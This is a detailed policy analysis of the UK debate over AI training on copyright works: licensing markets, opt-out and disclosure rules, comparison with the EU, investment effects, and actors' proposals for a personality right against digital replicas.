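The best argument for delay is that an exception would be hard to reverse. If Parliament let developers train on British television without permission and later regretted it, it could change the rule for the future, but it would be much harder to remove the programmes from models that companies had already built lawfully.

The value of an exception also depends on what American judges decide. If they hold that training is usually fair use, large developers can carry on training in the United States, and a British exception may attract very little of that work. If they hold that it usually isn't, a British exception could bring developers to the UK, but British creators would go unpaid for work that companies had to pay to use elsewhere. Ministers would understandably like to know how the American courts will rule before they decide.

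Delay has an advantage for creators too, because it keeps in place a copyright law that most of them like. But the Society of Authors told the government that the proposals for reform were causing uncertainty and hurting the market for licences. A company has less reason to pay for a licence now if it expects a change in the law to make one unnecessary.

AI companies have kept training their models while ministers decide what to do. In an interview for the writers' rights organisation ALCS, *If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026), Dinenage called the depth and breadth of creators' concerns about AI and copyright "striking" and stressed that they went well beyond stars such as McCartney and John. Famous musicians can probably survive a few more years of consultation, but a freelance illustrator or audiobook narrator who is losing work to AI may have left the profession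 before the dispute is settled.

The current law also puts British technology firms at a disadvantage. The largest developers told the government that they train their main models outside the UK, usually in the United States. British start-ups more often take one of these models and train it further on a smaller, specialist dataset, and they are less able to move that work abroad. UK copyright law therefore restricts them more than the American companies that built the models, although nobody in the debate intended this.

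In England, a copyright owner generally has six years from an infringement to sue. If a developer copied a film in London in early 2021, the owner's claim could expire in early 2027. The deadline can be later if the developer deliberately concealed the copying, but the owner would also have to prove the concealment.

Waiting for other countries may not bring the clarity ministers hope for, because their governments keep changing course too. In March the UK government reported that Australia had decided against a text and data mining exception. By October a leaked plan showed that the Australian government was considering an opt-out scheme like the one Britain had dropped, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026). American litigation could go on for years, and appeal courts may disagree with each other.

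On balance, ministers have good reason to wait before creating a new exception. The present law is fairly clear for developers in the UK, most respondents wanted to keep it, and a mistake would be hard to undo. Ministers have less reason to delay disclosure rules, which they could introduce without deciding whether training should need a licence. They say they lack evidence about how copyright and AI affect each other, and much of that evidence is in the training records of companies that have no duty to publish them.

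## Could AI companies ask permission and pay?

AI companies already pay for some of the material they train on, usually when one large owner controls a collection they can't easily get elsewhere. The companies say they couldn't do the same for the billions of items on the open web. Creators reply that collecting societies have licensed huge numbers of works for decades. Both are partly right, because developers could probably license most professionally made work if they had to, but much of the web has no owner they could realistically find. Even with licensing, an individual actor might receive very little.

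### What developers say, and the replies

OpenAI responded to the government's consultation in its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), asking for a broad exception that would let developers train on copyright works without permission, with no opt-out. Press Gazette reported that Google preferred an amended version of the opt-out plan.

OpenAI argues that a model learns patterns from works and doesn't republish them. It told the government that AI models "do not store training materials in a database", and it wanted the law to focus on what models produce. It suggested that the exception apply only if developers obtained their copies lawfully, used them only for training, and took reasonable steps to stop their models from producing infringing copies. The first condition would have excluded the shadow-library books that OpenAI has admitted using.

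The Meta-funded policy paper *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026) also argues that copyright can protect creators at the output stage even if developers are allowed to train freely.

This describes only the finished model, not the copies that developers make beforehand. Even for the finished model it isn't entirely true, given how much of *Harry Potter* researchers have recovered from chatbots. But many creators have a more basic objection, which is that developers train generative AI on their work without paying, and the AI then competes with them. A video generator that never repeats a line from any drama could still take work from the people who make dramas, and a rule against infringing output wouldn't help them.

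Developers also say that asking permission is unworkable. Technology companies told the UK government that much online content carries no information about who owns it, and that a single work adds so little value to a model that negotiating over it makes no sense. OpenAI added that compulsory licensing would favour the largest firms, which have their own data and can afford to buy more.

Creators answer that AI companies spend very little on licences. The Publishers' Association cited an estimate of 0.1% of their budgets. The UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economic impact assessment that accompanied the March report, puts the worldwide market for training datasets at £2.2 billion, about 1% of global investment in AI in 2024. These figures suggest that developers could afford to pay more. But the figures are low partly because developers get so much for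 free, so they don't show what licensing everything would cost.

Collecting societies are a better answer to the problem of scale. A pub that plays the radio buys a licence from a society, which divides the money among its members, so the pub doesn't have to contact every songwriter. UK societies represented more than 600,000 right holders in 2024–25 and paid them over £2.5 billion. But no society represents most of the people who have posted a holiday photograph or a restaurant review. The argument that licensing is impractical is therefore strong for the web as a whole but much weaker for films, novels and songs, which are what the actors say was stolen.

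The third argument is that strict rules would drive training abroad. OpenAI says American copyright law made it possible to commit to Stargate, its $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure in the United States. It also opposes applying UK copyright rules to models trained elsewhere. It asks which owner a developer in Japan should pay if a work has one owner in Japan and another in Britain.

However, the UK Government knows of no leading general-purpose model trained in a UK data centre, so there is little of that work to lose. A more realistic worry is that stricter rules could drive away start-ups that adapt existing models. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, suggested a compromise in *Copyright and AI* (2025). The law would allow copying for any research before a product reaches the market, and duties to disclose and license would begin once it does.

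Many copyright owners want UK rules to cover models trained abroad, as Kidron's first amendments would have done. Companies might respond by withholding their models from the UK. Meta kept a Llama model out of the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. Officials have seen no such withdrawals in response to the EU's transparency rules, but this is only mildly reassuring because publishing a summary of training data is far cheaper than licensing every work.

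OpenAI also suggested combining the exception with a law against unauthorised replicas of artists' voices and likenesses. It could therefore support something close to the actors' main demand while refusing to ask permission for training.

### What companies have paid for

Companies were already buying permission to mine text before ChatGPT came out in 2022. According to the Publishers' Association, UK academic publishers earned £335 million from commercial text and data mining licences in 2021.

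CREATe counted the deals with AI companies announced between March 2023 and February 2025 and found that 68% were in news, 14% in images and 7% in academic publishing. The buyers were more often specialist AI firms such as OpenAI than older technology giants, which have other sources of data, including their own platforms.

Most of the known prices come from 2024. The UK government puts OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the owner of The Times and The Sun, at around £40 million a year, and smaller news deals at around £4 million. The academic publisher Taylor & Francis made at least $10 million from one agreement, and Wiley reportedly made $21–23 million from several. In 2025 the New York Times licensed its journalism to Amazon for a reported $20–25 million a year.

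News publishers have continued both to sign deals with AI companies and to sue them. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that in October 2026 CNN and Reach, which owns the Mirror and the Express, became Google's latest AI news partners, while USA Today's owner sued OpenAI. A partnership may only cover showing news in an AI product, so it isn't always evidence that the AI company paid to train on that news.

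In music, some agreements have come out of lawsuits. Universal and Warner sued the song generator Udio and later signed licences with it. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and music, reached an agreement with Merlin, a licensing body for independent labels. The parties haven't published the prices.

Film and television have produced far fewer deals. In 2024 the Hollywood studio Lionsgate agreed to let Runway train a custom model on its catalogue. In December 2025 Disney announced that OpenAI's video generator, Sora, would be able to depict more than 200 of its characters. The announced terms excluded actors' voices and likenesses, which protected actors from one kind of imitation but also meant they had nothing to license under the best-known screen deal.

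Developers tend to pay when they can't get the material otherwise or when someone is suing them. OpenAI and Google both bought licences from Reddit after it stopped letting crawlers copy its users' posts without permission. *AI Licensing Isn't the Enemy of AI Innovation, It's the Backbone* (Kupferschmid, 2026) reports that copyright owners had filed more than 100 lawsuits against AI companies by mid-2026. Kupferschmid runs the Copyright Alliance, an American group that represents copyright owners. If American judges decide that most training is fair use, developers will have less reason to buy licences for work that anyone can find online.

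### How much might one person get?

HarperCollins asked authors whether it could license their books for AI training at $5,000 a title, split equally between author and publisher. Hundreds agreed and the buyer was Microsoft, according to reports. Because the price per book is public, it can be used for a calculation.

The author gets $2,500. An agent's 15% fee would leave $2,125, or about $1,060 each for two co-authors. That is a welcome bonus for a book that has stopped selling, but not enough to live on. The actor who narrated the audiobook would get nothing from a licence that covers only the text.

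At the same price of $5,000 each, the 196,640 books in Books3 would cost an AI company about $980 million. The five million or more copies that Anthropic downloaded from LibGen would cost at least $25 billion, roughly a tenth of everything invested in AI worldwide in 2024. A large developer could afford a good library, but not every book it can find. It would presumably negotiate a lower price for a bulk purchase, so each author would receive less.

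An actor's share would probably be smaller still, because so many people work on a film or programme. If a producer licensed one episode of a drama for the same $5,000 and divided half of it equally among 50 cast and crew, each would get $50. High-quality footage may well be worth more, and a star could negotiate a larger share. But the producer might keep all the money, since the new Pact agreement doesn't explicitly require producers to share income from training licences.

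### Licences for people without a catalogue

Serena Dederding of the Copyright Licensing Agency told a committee of the UK Parliament that direct deals tend to be between larger AI developers and larger publishers and news organisations. Her agency, which sells licences for copying from books and journals, has been developing a collective licence for everyone else. The licence would cover using text for training, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) and retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up material while answering a question.

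The CLA first planned to launch the licence in the third quarter of 2025, but in March 2026 the government described it as still in development. Wiggin's *AI and Publishing* says publishers have been able to opt in to the scheme, which will operate alongside direct deals. Compare the Cloud's *Publishers launch collective AI licensing scheme* says AI companies will pay a fee and get the works from an online store. The store would give developers a practical way to get clean, legal copies of thousands of books.

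Not everyone wants collective licensing. OpenAI told the government not to encourage such schemes, arguing that they would amount to an opt-in system and slow development. Meta said that pressure to use them would make the UK "highly unattractive" to developers. The record companies' trade body, the BPI, prefers direct deals because it says collective licences for recordings earn only a fraction of what direct deals do.

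A licence for text could pay a screenwriter whose scripts are in print, but not the actors who performed them. The British Equity Collecting Society, which collects some payments for performers, instead proposed a right to "equitable remuneration" for AI training, like the one performers already have when radio stations play their recordings. This could pay actors who have signed away control of their performances, as long as the law prevented them from signing away the payment too. It would meet the complaint about money but not the one about consent, because actors still couldn't refuse.

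### The Creative Content Exchange

In January 2026 the government announced a pilot of the Creative Content Exchange, a marketplace where AI developers and others could buy access to digitised cultural material. According to the Museums Association's *Museums to take part in AI marketplace pilot* (2026), 12 cultural organisations were to take part at first, with a working platform due that summer.

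SXSW London's *Creative Content Exchange* describes a "small, closed pilot" that the Natural History Museum organised with the culture department and the public research funder UKRI. The government wanted it to test several ways of charging for content. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons think it could eventually ease the conflict between developers and copyright owners.

A museum can sell high-quality scans of its collection even when the objects are out of copyright, because developers would otherwise have to photograph everything themselves. The exchange may give museums a new source of income. It does much less for actors, because museums have no right to sell a producer's back catalogue of television dramas.

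### How a website says no

Someone who doesn't want to sell can try to keep crawlers away, usually with a robots.txt file at the top level of their website, which compliant crawlers check before copying anything else. The owner can name specific crawlers in the file, for example using the lines `User-agent: GPTBot` and `Disallow: /` to ask OpenAI not to run its training crawler on any part of the site.

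A website's robots.txt file is only a request not to crawl. The News Media Association alleges that some AI developers disguise their crawlers as human readers or as other companies' bots. Website owners also have to know a particular crawler's name to exclude it, and new crawlers keep appearing. If the same crawler collects pages for both a search engine and an AI system, blocking it may make the site harder to find. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an international standards body, is working on a way for sites to refuse AI training while allowing search, but in March 2026 its members still disagreed on important points.

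Website owners can also use stronger tools. In 2025, Cloudflare, which manages traffic for many websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default, though site owners can let them in, sometimes for a fee. By one estimate, 79% of leading news sites use some protection against AI scraping.

None of this controls copies on other people's sites. If a viewer uploads a scene from a drama to a video platform, the crawler will check the platform's robots.txt file, not the producer's. The producer can ask the platform to remove the clip, but has to find it first, and someone else may have posted it again by then.

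Another approach is to put the refusal in the work's file as metadata. Adobe, for example, proposed a "do not train" tag that would travel with an image or video. But many platforms strip out metadata when people upload files, and older copies never had the tag. OpenAI itself makes both criticisms. Creators and developers broadly agree that current opt-out tools work badly, but creators conclude that companies should ask first, while OpenAI concludes that they shouldn't have to ask.

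The academic lawyers of BILETA call another problem "opt-out shopping". If one site forbids training on a work but another site with the same work doesn't, a developer could rely on the second. A central register of works would be more promising, because a developer could check material against it wherever it came from, including material already in its datasets. The European Commission has ordered a study of whether this would be feasible. For a film, someone would still have to decide whether the producer, writer, composer and actors could each object separately.

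British creators oppose opt-outs abroad as well. In October 2026 all 23 members of the Creators' Rights Alliance urged Australia not to adopt one (*Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government*, 2026). British works are online there too, so their owners would have to deal with another country's system.

### What would companies have to disclose?

Over 90% of people who answered the consultation's question on disclosure thought developers should disclose the sources of their training material, but they disagreed about how much detail to require. A company could describe its data in general terms, name the datasets and websites it used, or list every work. It could also disclose which crawlers it runs, when and why.

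Copyright owners say they need disclosure to enforce their rights because they can't sue over copying they don't know about. In a survey by an artists' collecting society, 22% of respondents had identified their work in AI training and 63% were unsure. England has a small claims procedure for copyright disputes worth up to £10,000, with little risk of having to pay the other side's costs. An illustrator could use it against an AI company, but would need some evidence that the company copied the illustration.

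Developers generally support high-level disclosure. TechUK, the industry's trade body, asked for requirements "proportionate" to the type of model. OpenAI wants to describe its sources in narrative form, without listing works or web addresses, which it considers trade secrets. Start-ups worry about the cost of identifying every work, especially when one web page contains several with different owners. The government agrees that full lists of copyright works may not be feasible.

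Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets, is less worried, and told the government that good documentation needn't be a great burden with the right tools. Both claims may be true, because documenting the source of a dataset is much easier than identifying every copyright owner whose work it contains.

OpenAI also defended its position by saying that greater transparency would "intensify rights holders' demands for mass data licensing", an outcome that copyright owners hope for.

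Some respondents suggested two levels of disclosure. The public would see a list of datasets, and a copyright owner who suspected a particular use could ask the company to check. This seems the most sensible approach, since developers wouldn't have to publish billions of entries and a producer could still ask about one drama. But even a complete list of titles wouldn't have saved Getty's training claim, which failed because there was no evidence of training in the UK. To help people enforce UK copyright, companies would also have to disclose where they copied the works.

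#### The EU's rules

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training data. The requirement applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it was trained. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine companies that break the rules.

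A provider has to fill in a standard template. It must identify the main public datasets, describe its crawlers and what they collected, and state whether it used customers' data or synthetic data. It must also list the most heavily scraped websites, normally the top 10% by volume of content. It doesn't have to list individual works or reveal trade secrets. If a company trained on scenes from a British drama that viewers had posted to a video platform, the summary might name the platform but not the drama.

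The Act also requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice promise to obey robots.txt and respect refusals recorded in metadata.

These duties exist alongside a copyright exception that the UK doesn't have. *AI, Copyright, and the Commons* (Hollich, 2026) says of a case between the Hungarian publisher Like Company and Google that the exception allows training but a model's output may infringe. European creators therefore get more information than British ones, but weaker control over commercial training unless they opt out.

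British creators can read the EU summaries too, and California has required developers to publish a high-level description of their datasets since January 2026. A UK rule that copied these requirements would add little for a large producer that already operates in Europe. The House of Lords communications committee wanted British rules to require more detail than the EU's.

### Would changing the law bring investment?

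In their March 2026 impact assessment, officials compared three possible reforms with leaving the law alone. They considered one future in which developers keep training freely abroad and licensing remains limited, and another in which court rulings, foreign laws or better blocking tools make licensing more common. They described the likely effects on copyright owners, developers and users of AI, but didn't put a monetary value on any option or choose between them.

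A member of the House of Lords asked in April whether this was enough to satisfy the 2025 Act. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the Act required an assessment of each option's economic impact (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The assessment's large economic figures are easy to misuse because none of them measures the effect of changing copyright law. The creative industries contributed £146 billion to the economy in 2024, and the AI sector about £12 billion. The AI sector could contribute £20–90 billion in 2030, and AI use across the whole economy could add £55–140 billion that year. The £146 billion includes £62 billion from IT and software, a category that contains many AI companies. Film, television, radio and photography together accounted for £24 billion.

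Officials thought that a broad exception with no opt-out would help the AI sector most and probably reduce creators' licensing income. Requiring licences for every model sold in Britain could increase that income, unless developers withdrew their models. The effect of an exception with an opt-out would depend on how many owners opted out and whether developers complied.

Evidence that copyright keeps investment away is mixed. Officials concluded that the present law "effectively prohibits" training foundation models, the large general-purpose kind, in the UK. British companies' share of notable new AI models fell from about 11% in 2010–14 to 3% in 2020–24, and to zero in 2025. But UK copyright law became slightly more permissive in 2014, when a research exception was added, so copyright can't be the whole explanation for the decline. It may matter more now because models need far more data.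 Officials also mention energy costs and a shortage of computing power, which a copyright exception wouldn't fix.

About a third of UK AI start-ups in one survey were considering moving abroad. They were more likely to mention funding and access to a larger market than regulation of any kind. Among businesses in general, only about 1% said copyright-related legal risks were preventing or delaying their use of AI.

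A new exception might therefore bring little training of the largest models to Britain unless the country also offered cheap electricity and enough computing power. It could make more difference to small British firms that adapt existing models. The UK Government has promised to collect more evidence about these firms, and has commissioned research on how creative businesses license their work to AI companies.

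## Would the personality right the actors want stop the use of their work?

It mostly wouldn't. Actors could use a personality right against somebody who made a convincing AI copy of them, but a company could keep training models on their films as long as the models produced no such copies. Conversely, even if AI companies bought a licence for every film they trained on, people could still make deepfakes of the cast.

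### What Equity is asking for

Equity wants a new law to protect a person's physical appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement. As Inquisitr describes it, the law would give professional performers a property right in their likeness, which they could license for agreed uses and periods. It would also let anyone object to unauthorised digital replicas and to false attribution, which would presumably include crediting people with words they never spoke.

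The property right is the commercial part of the personality right. It would let an actor license her voice to a satnav company for two years and sue a rival company that cloned it without her permission. The right to object is closer to the moral rights that authors have. A teacher whose face appears in a fake advert probably hasn't lost a fee, but he could still make the advertiser take it down.

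Equity's conference voted in 2025 to lobby for rights that would help artists both protect and license their likeness, according to the Morning Star's *Creatives need a 'regime of personality rights' to protect them against AI*. The 2026 letter doesn't mention licensing. Its signatories want rights they can use "to prevent malicious digital replicas being made of us". A garden centre that clones an actor's voice to advertise its compost isn't malicious in any ordinary sense, but a licensable right is of little use if it doesn't cover that. Equity's plan depends on permission rather than malice, so it is the better guide to what the union wants.

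The right's effect would also depend heavily on who is liable. The UK government reported that some respondents to its consultation thought users, not AI developers, should be responsible for unauthorised replicas. If Parliament agreed, the new right would give developers very little reason to change what they train on.

### Four ways to use an actor

Suppose a developer in London downloads an actor's films without permission and trains a video generator on them. The table compares what the actor and the films' producers could do about four results. The row on uploaded photographs concerns another company's generator, which was trained only on licensed footage that doesn't include the actor.

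| What happens | Copyright | Performers' rights | Proposed personality right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generator's clips resemble nobody | The producers very probably have a claim over the training copies | Whoever holds the right over copies of her performances very probably has a claim over the training copies | No claim |
| The generator puts her double in a new scene | A claim over the training copies, but probably not over the clip | A claim over the training copies, but probably not over the clip | She can object to the clip |
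| A user uploads photographs of her and the other generator animates them | The photographer may have a claim | No claim | She can object to the clip |
| The generator reproduces a scene from one of her films | A claim over the training copies and probably the clip | A claim over the training copies and probably the clip | Unclear, and probably no claim if the scene is unaltered |

A developer that takes films and builds a product out of them has done what the signatories call theft, even when the product's clips resemble nobody. But in that case there is no replica, so the actor has nothing to object to under the right the signatories propose.

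A lawyer might try to extend the right by arguing that training on footage of a face is a use of the person's likeness and so needs a licence. That rule would be drastic, because developers would need permission from every recognisable person in every clip, including passers-by in the background of a news report. If Parliament wanted to give actors a veto over training, it could do so more simply by strengthening their rights over copies of their performances.

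The two grievances overlap most when the generator puts the actor's double in a new scene. Copyright and performers' rights probably won't help her against the clip itself, because it doesn't copy an existing work or a performance she gave.

A personality right would have two advantages. The actor would hold it herself, at least at first, so she wouldn't need the producer to sue for her. It could also apply to a replica made or watched in Britain even if the developer did all its training in California, where neither UK copyright nor UK performers' rights apply.

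It is less clear what she would win. The developer could keep using a model trained on her films but block her name and refuse requests for her face, much as Stability blocked the prompts that produced Getty's examples. But users find ways around filters, and a developer that couldn't reliably prevent her double from appearing might leave her footage out of the training data for its next model. The right could therefore indirectly discourage some training, mostly on footage of people whom users want to copy.

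Stars would benefit from this more than other actors. A company that wants to sell an authorised double of a star needs the star's agreement, and the star can demand terms on training in return. Few people would pay for a double of an actor who plays nurses and police officers in hospital dramas, though her performances may be just as useful for training a generator to show how people walk or cry.

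A user who uploads photographs of the actor needs no film. The photographer may have a copyright claim because the user copied the pictures, but the actor has one only if she owns the copyright, for example because they were selfies. She has no performers' rights in a photograph. Of the three rights, only the personality right is designed for this situation. A victory for creators in the dispute over AI training would not help her here, because this developer had a licence for everything it trained on.

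The position is almost reversed when the generator reproduces a scene from one of her films. Copyright and performers' rights are strongest here, though an actor who has assigned her rights must leave the claim to the producer. Whether the scene is also a "digital replica" depends on the definition, since she gave that performance and the scene doesn't show her saying anything she didn't say.

Under the NO FAKES Act, a bill before the US Congress, something counts as a replica only if it shows a person doing something they didn't perform, or materially alters something they did perform. Shortly before the British letter came out, Bryan Lourd, head of the talent agency CAA, urged Congress to pass the bill, Inquisitr reports. If Britain adopted a similar definition, the personality right would not cover an exact copy of the scene, though it might cover a version with new dialogue.

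### Where one right could cover both

The right would come closest to stopping training if a company trained a model on a single person. Suppose a voice-cloning firm uses an audiobook narrator's recordings to build a synthetic version of her voice. The only purpose of the training is to make a replica. If the law prohibited making replicas without consent, the narrator could probably object before the firm sold any audio made with it.

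Recordings of performers are convenient material for copying a particular performer. In a statement published by Equity (2026) on 30 September, Paul W Fleming said entertainment was a high-risk industry partly because wide audiences can get hold of performers' recorded work. The developer of a general video generator, by contrast, trains it on footage of enormous numbers of people and may not want to copy any of them.

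American experience also suggests that a right over likeness does little to stop general training. Most US states have a right of publicity, which covers the commercial use of a person's identity. California, where many of the largest AI developers are based, has had one for decades, but authors and film studios suing AI companies there over training have relied mainly on copyright.

The UK government asked whether its proposals on training would give people enough control over their image and voice in AI output. It reported that most of those who replied thought the proposals wouldn't. Some said transparency might help to a limited extent, but couldn't by itself prevent unauthorised use.

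Pact, which represents producers, wanted almost the opposite of what the actors now want. It advised against new legislation on replicas and asked for strong transparency rules on training instead. This is understandable, since producers usually own the films that developers copy and gain little from a right that belongs to the actor. Replicas imitate actors, and an actor who has assigned her performers' rights may gain little directly from the transparency rules.

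### What existing law covers

The signatories write that "there are no protections in place" against replicas, which is an exaggeration. The law of passing off lets a person with a commercial reputation sue a business that misleads customers and causes damage, for example by faking an endorsement. The racing driver Eddie Irvine won such a case in 2002 over a doctored photograph in a radio station's advertising. But according to the UK government, no British court had tested this on an AI replica by March 2026, and little-known actors would struggle to prove the necessary reputation. Privacy law can help when a replica exposes or appears to expose someone's private life, but is much less useful against a cloned voice in an ordinary advert. Data protection law can also apply to replicas, although Equity complained to the government that the courts weren't enforcing it properly. The criminal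 law is strictest on sexual material. It is an offence to create or share a fake intimate image of someone without consent, so the "abusive sexualised videos" mentioned in the letter are often already illegal. People still make them, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights heard evidence about their effect on women and girls for its September 2026 report.

### The case for a new right

Advertisers imitated performers' voices long before AI. In 1959 the British actor Alastair Sim tried to stop Heinz from using a television advert in which another actor imitated his voice, but the courts refused him an injunction. In the 1980s Ford hired one of Bette Midler's former backing singers to imitate her in a car commercial. Midler won damages in California because the state's law recognised a right in her distinctive voice.

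AI has made imitation easy enough for anyone to do. Warner Music and Sony Music told the UK government that people had uploaded several thousand unauthorised voice clones of their artists to streaming services. Someone also used an AI recreation of the voice of Stephen Fry, who signed the letter, to narrate a documentary without his permission.

Legal scholars have considered whether to extend the rights performers already have. Mathilde Pavis, an academic and lawyer who specialises in digital cloning, argued in a 2021 article that performers' rights could help to regulate deepfakes. Lord Justice Arnold, a Court of Appeal judge, argues in his book *Performers' Rights* for bringing performers "into the copyright fold proper", according to the UK government.

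Extending performers' rights to imitations would help an actor if a generator restaged her famous speech shot by shot. It would help less if a double of her read out a political speech she had never performed, because there would be no original performance to compare it with. The best argument for a separate right is that making an actor appear to say something can harm her even when no work is copied.

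Dignity is another argument for the right. People have an interest in not becoming someone else's puppet, even if a fake of them earns no money and deceives nobody. Passing off can't protect that interest because it deals with misleading customers. Equity's right to object would protect it, and would let members of the public bring a claim without being famous.

The licensable half of the plan fits less comfortably with dignity, because if performers can sell control of their likeness, someone may pressure them to. The American scholar Jennifer Rothman warned in *The Right of Publicity* (2018) that transferable rights can leave people without control over their own identities. In the British consultation, some performers wanted control that nobody could transfer, while organisations that represent performers commercially often wanted a right they could assign.

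If actors could assign the personality right outright, it might soon belong to the companies that hire them. Actors already sign away much of their control over recordings, and a producer could easily add a clause on likeness to the same contract. Equity's formula of licences for "agreed uses and periods" would guard against this if the law allowed only such licences.

### Parody, drama and innovation

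The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big American studios, told the government that even a well-drafted law might discourage free expression, including parody and storytelling. Its members have a commercial interest in not having to seek new permissions, but the concern is reasonable.

Kenneth Branagh, who signed the letter, played Boris Johnson in the television drama *This England* under heavy make-up. If the producers had used AI to complete the likeness, Johnson might have been able to object under a broad right covering "mannerisms, movements and likeness". The signatories want politicians to have this right too, and politicians have obvious reasons to object to unflattering dramas. In comedy, ITV's *Deep Fake Neighbour Wars* put AI-generated celebrity faces on little-known impressionists, so a strict rule would have protected some performers by taking work from others.

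Parliament could deal with much of this by writing an exception for parody and drama, as it did for parody in copyright law in 2014. Martinkutė reports in *Seime siūloma drausti balso, atvaizdo imitacijas be sutikimo, išimčių nedarant net parodijoms* that a proposal in Lithuania's parliament would instead ban realistic imitations of a person's voice or appearance without consent, even in parody and satire. The letter's emphasis on "malicious" replicas might leave more room for satire, but the target of effective satire may well consider it malicious.

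A broad definition could also cover things that have little to do with acting. Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, planned a bill in September 2026 to ban the creation of "digital twins" without explicit consent, using the standard of consent that data protection law requires for sensitive information. Her outline, *Personal Data (Digital Twin)*, includes both deepfakes and the profiles that technology platforms build from people's purchases and viewing habits. She suggests possible exemptions, such as educational research and people who have died. She proposed the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, a procedure that gives backbench MPs a short speech and very rarely produces a law.

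The objection about innovation seems weaker. In the March report, ministers listed useful replicas such as natural-sounding dubbing, synthetic voices for disabled people and the younger Harrison Ford in *Indiana Jones and the Dial of Destiny*. In most of these cases the person being replicated can agree, so a right based on consent wouldn't prevent the replica. It would add paperwork, and it might make developers block harmless requests to be safe. Anthropic asked the government to avoid rules so broad that they would impede "new creativity and expression". A careful definition could probably avoid that.

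### The government's delayed consultation

Ministers accept much of the case for reform. In the March 2026 report, the UK government wrote that existing protections don't give most people "meaningful control of their image or voice". It proposed to explore several options, including a new personality right, but didn't commit to creating one. When officials met groups representing creators, producers and collecting societies, a personality right was the most popular intervention. The government also noted that Denmark was proposing separate replica rights for performers and the general public, a division similar to Equity's.

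The House of Lords communications committee had asked for protection against harmful output "in the style of" a creator as well as against replicas, according to Wiggin's *AI, copyright and the creative industries: government responds to committee report*. That could help an illustrator whose style a model imitates. It is also closer to the complaint about training, because models usually learn a style from the creator's work.

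In a statement published by the UK Parliament, ministers promised to open a consultation on digital replicas in the summer, but did not do so. On 30 September Lisa Nandy told the Labour Party conference that she would "tackle abusive and non-consensual images", and Equity responded by asking for personality rights. Two weeks later, in a letter published by the House of Commons, Caroline Dinenage was still asking when the consultation would launch.

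On the day of the actors' letter, Nandy's department promised to start by the end of the year and said it would look at ways to safeguard image rights "while protecting legitimate innovation". Ministers had stated this position in almost the same words in March. Inquisitr couldn't immediately establish whether Nandy or the government had replied to the letter itself.

The consultation had therefore not opened by 30 November, and its questions weren't public. It will probably include few questions about training. According to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report*, ministers divided their work after the March report into four areas. Replicas are one area, and creators' control over their works online is another, which has its own review. The other two are labelling and support for smaller creative organisations.

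Actors could still raise AI training in their responses. Models built to copy one person would be a good place to start, because ministers can't decide whether someone may replicate a narrator's voice without considering the recordings used to make the replica.
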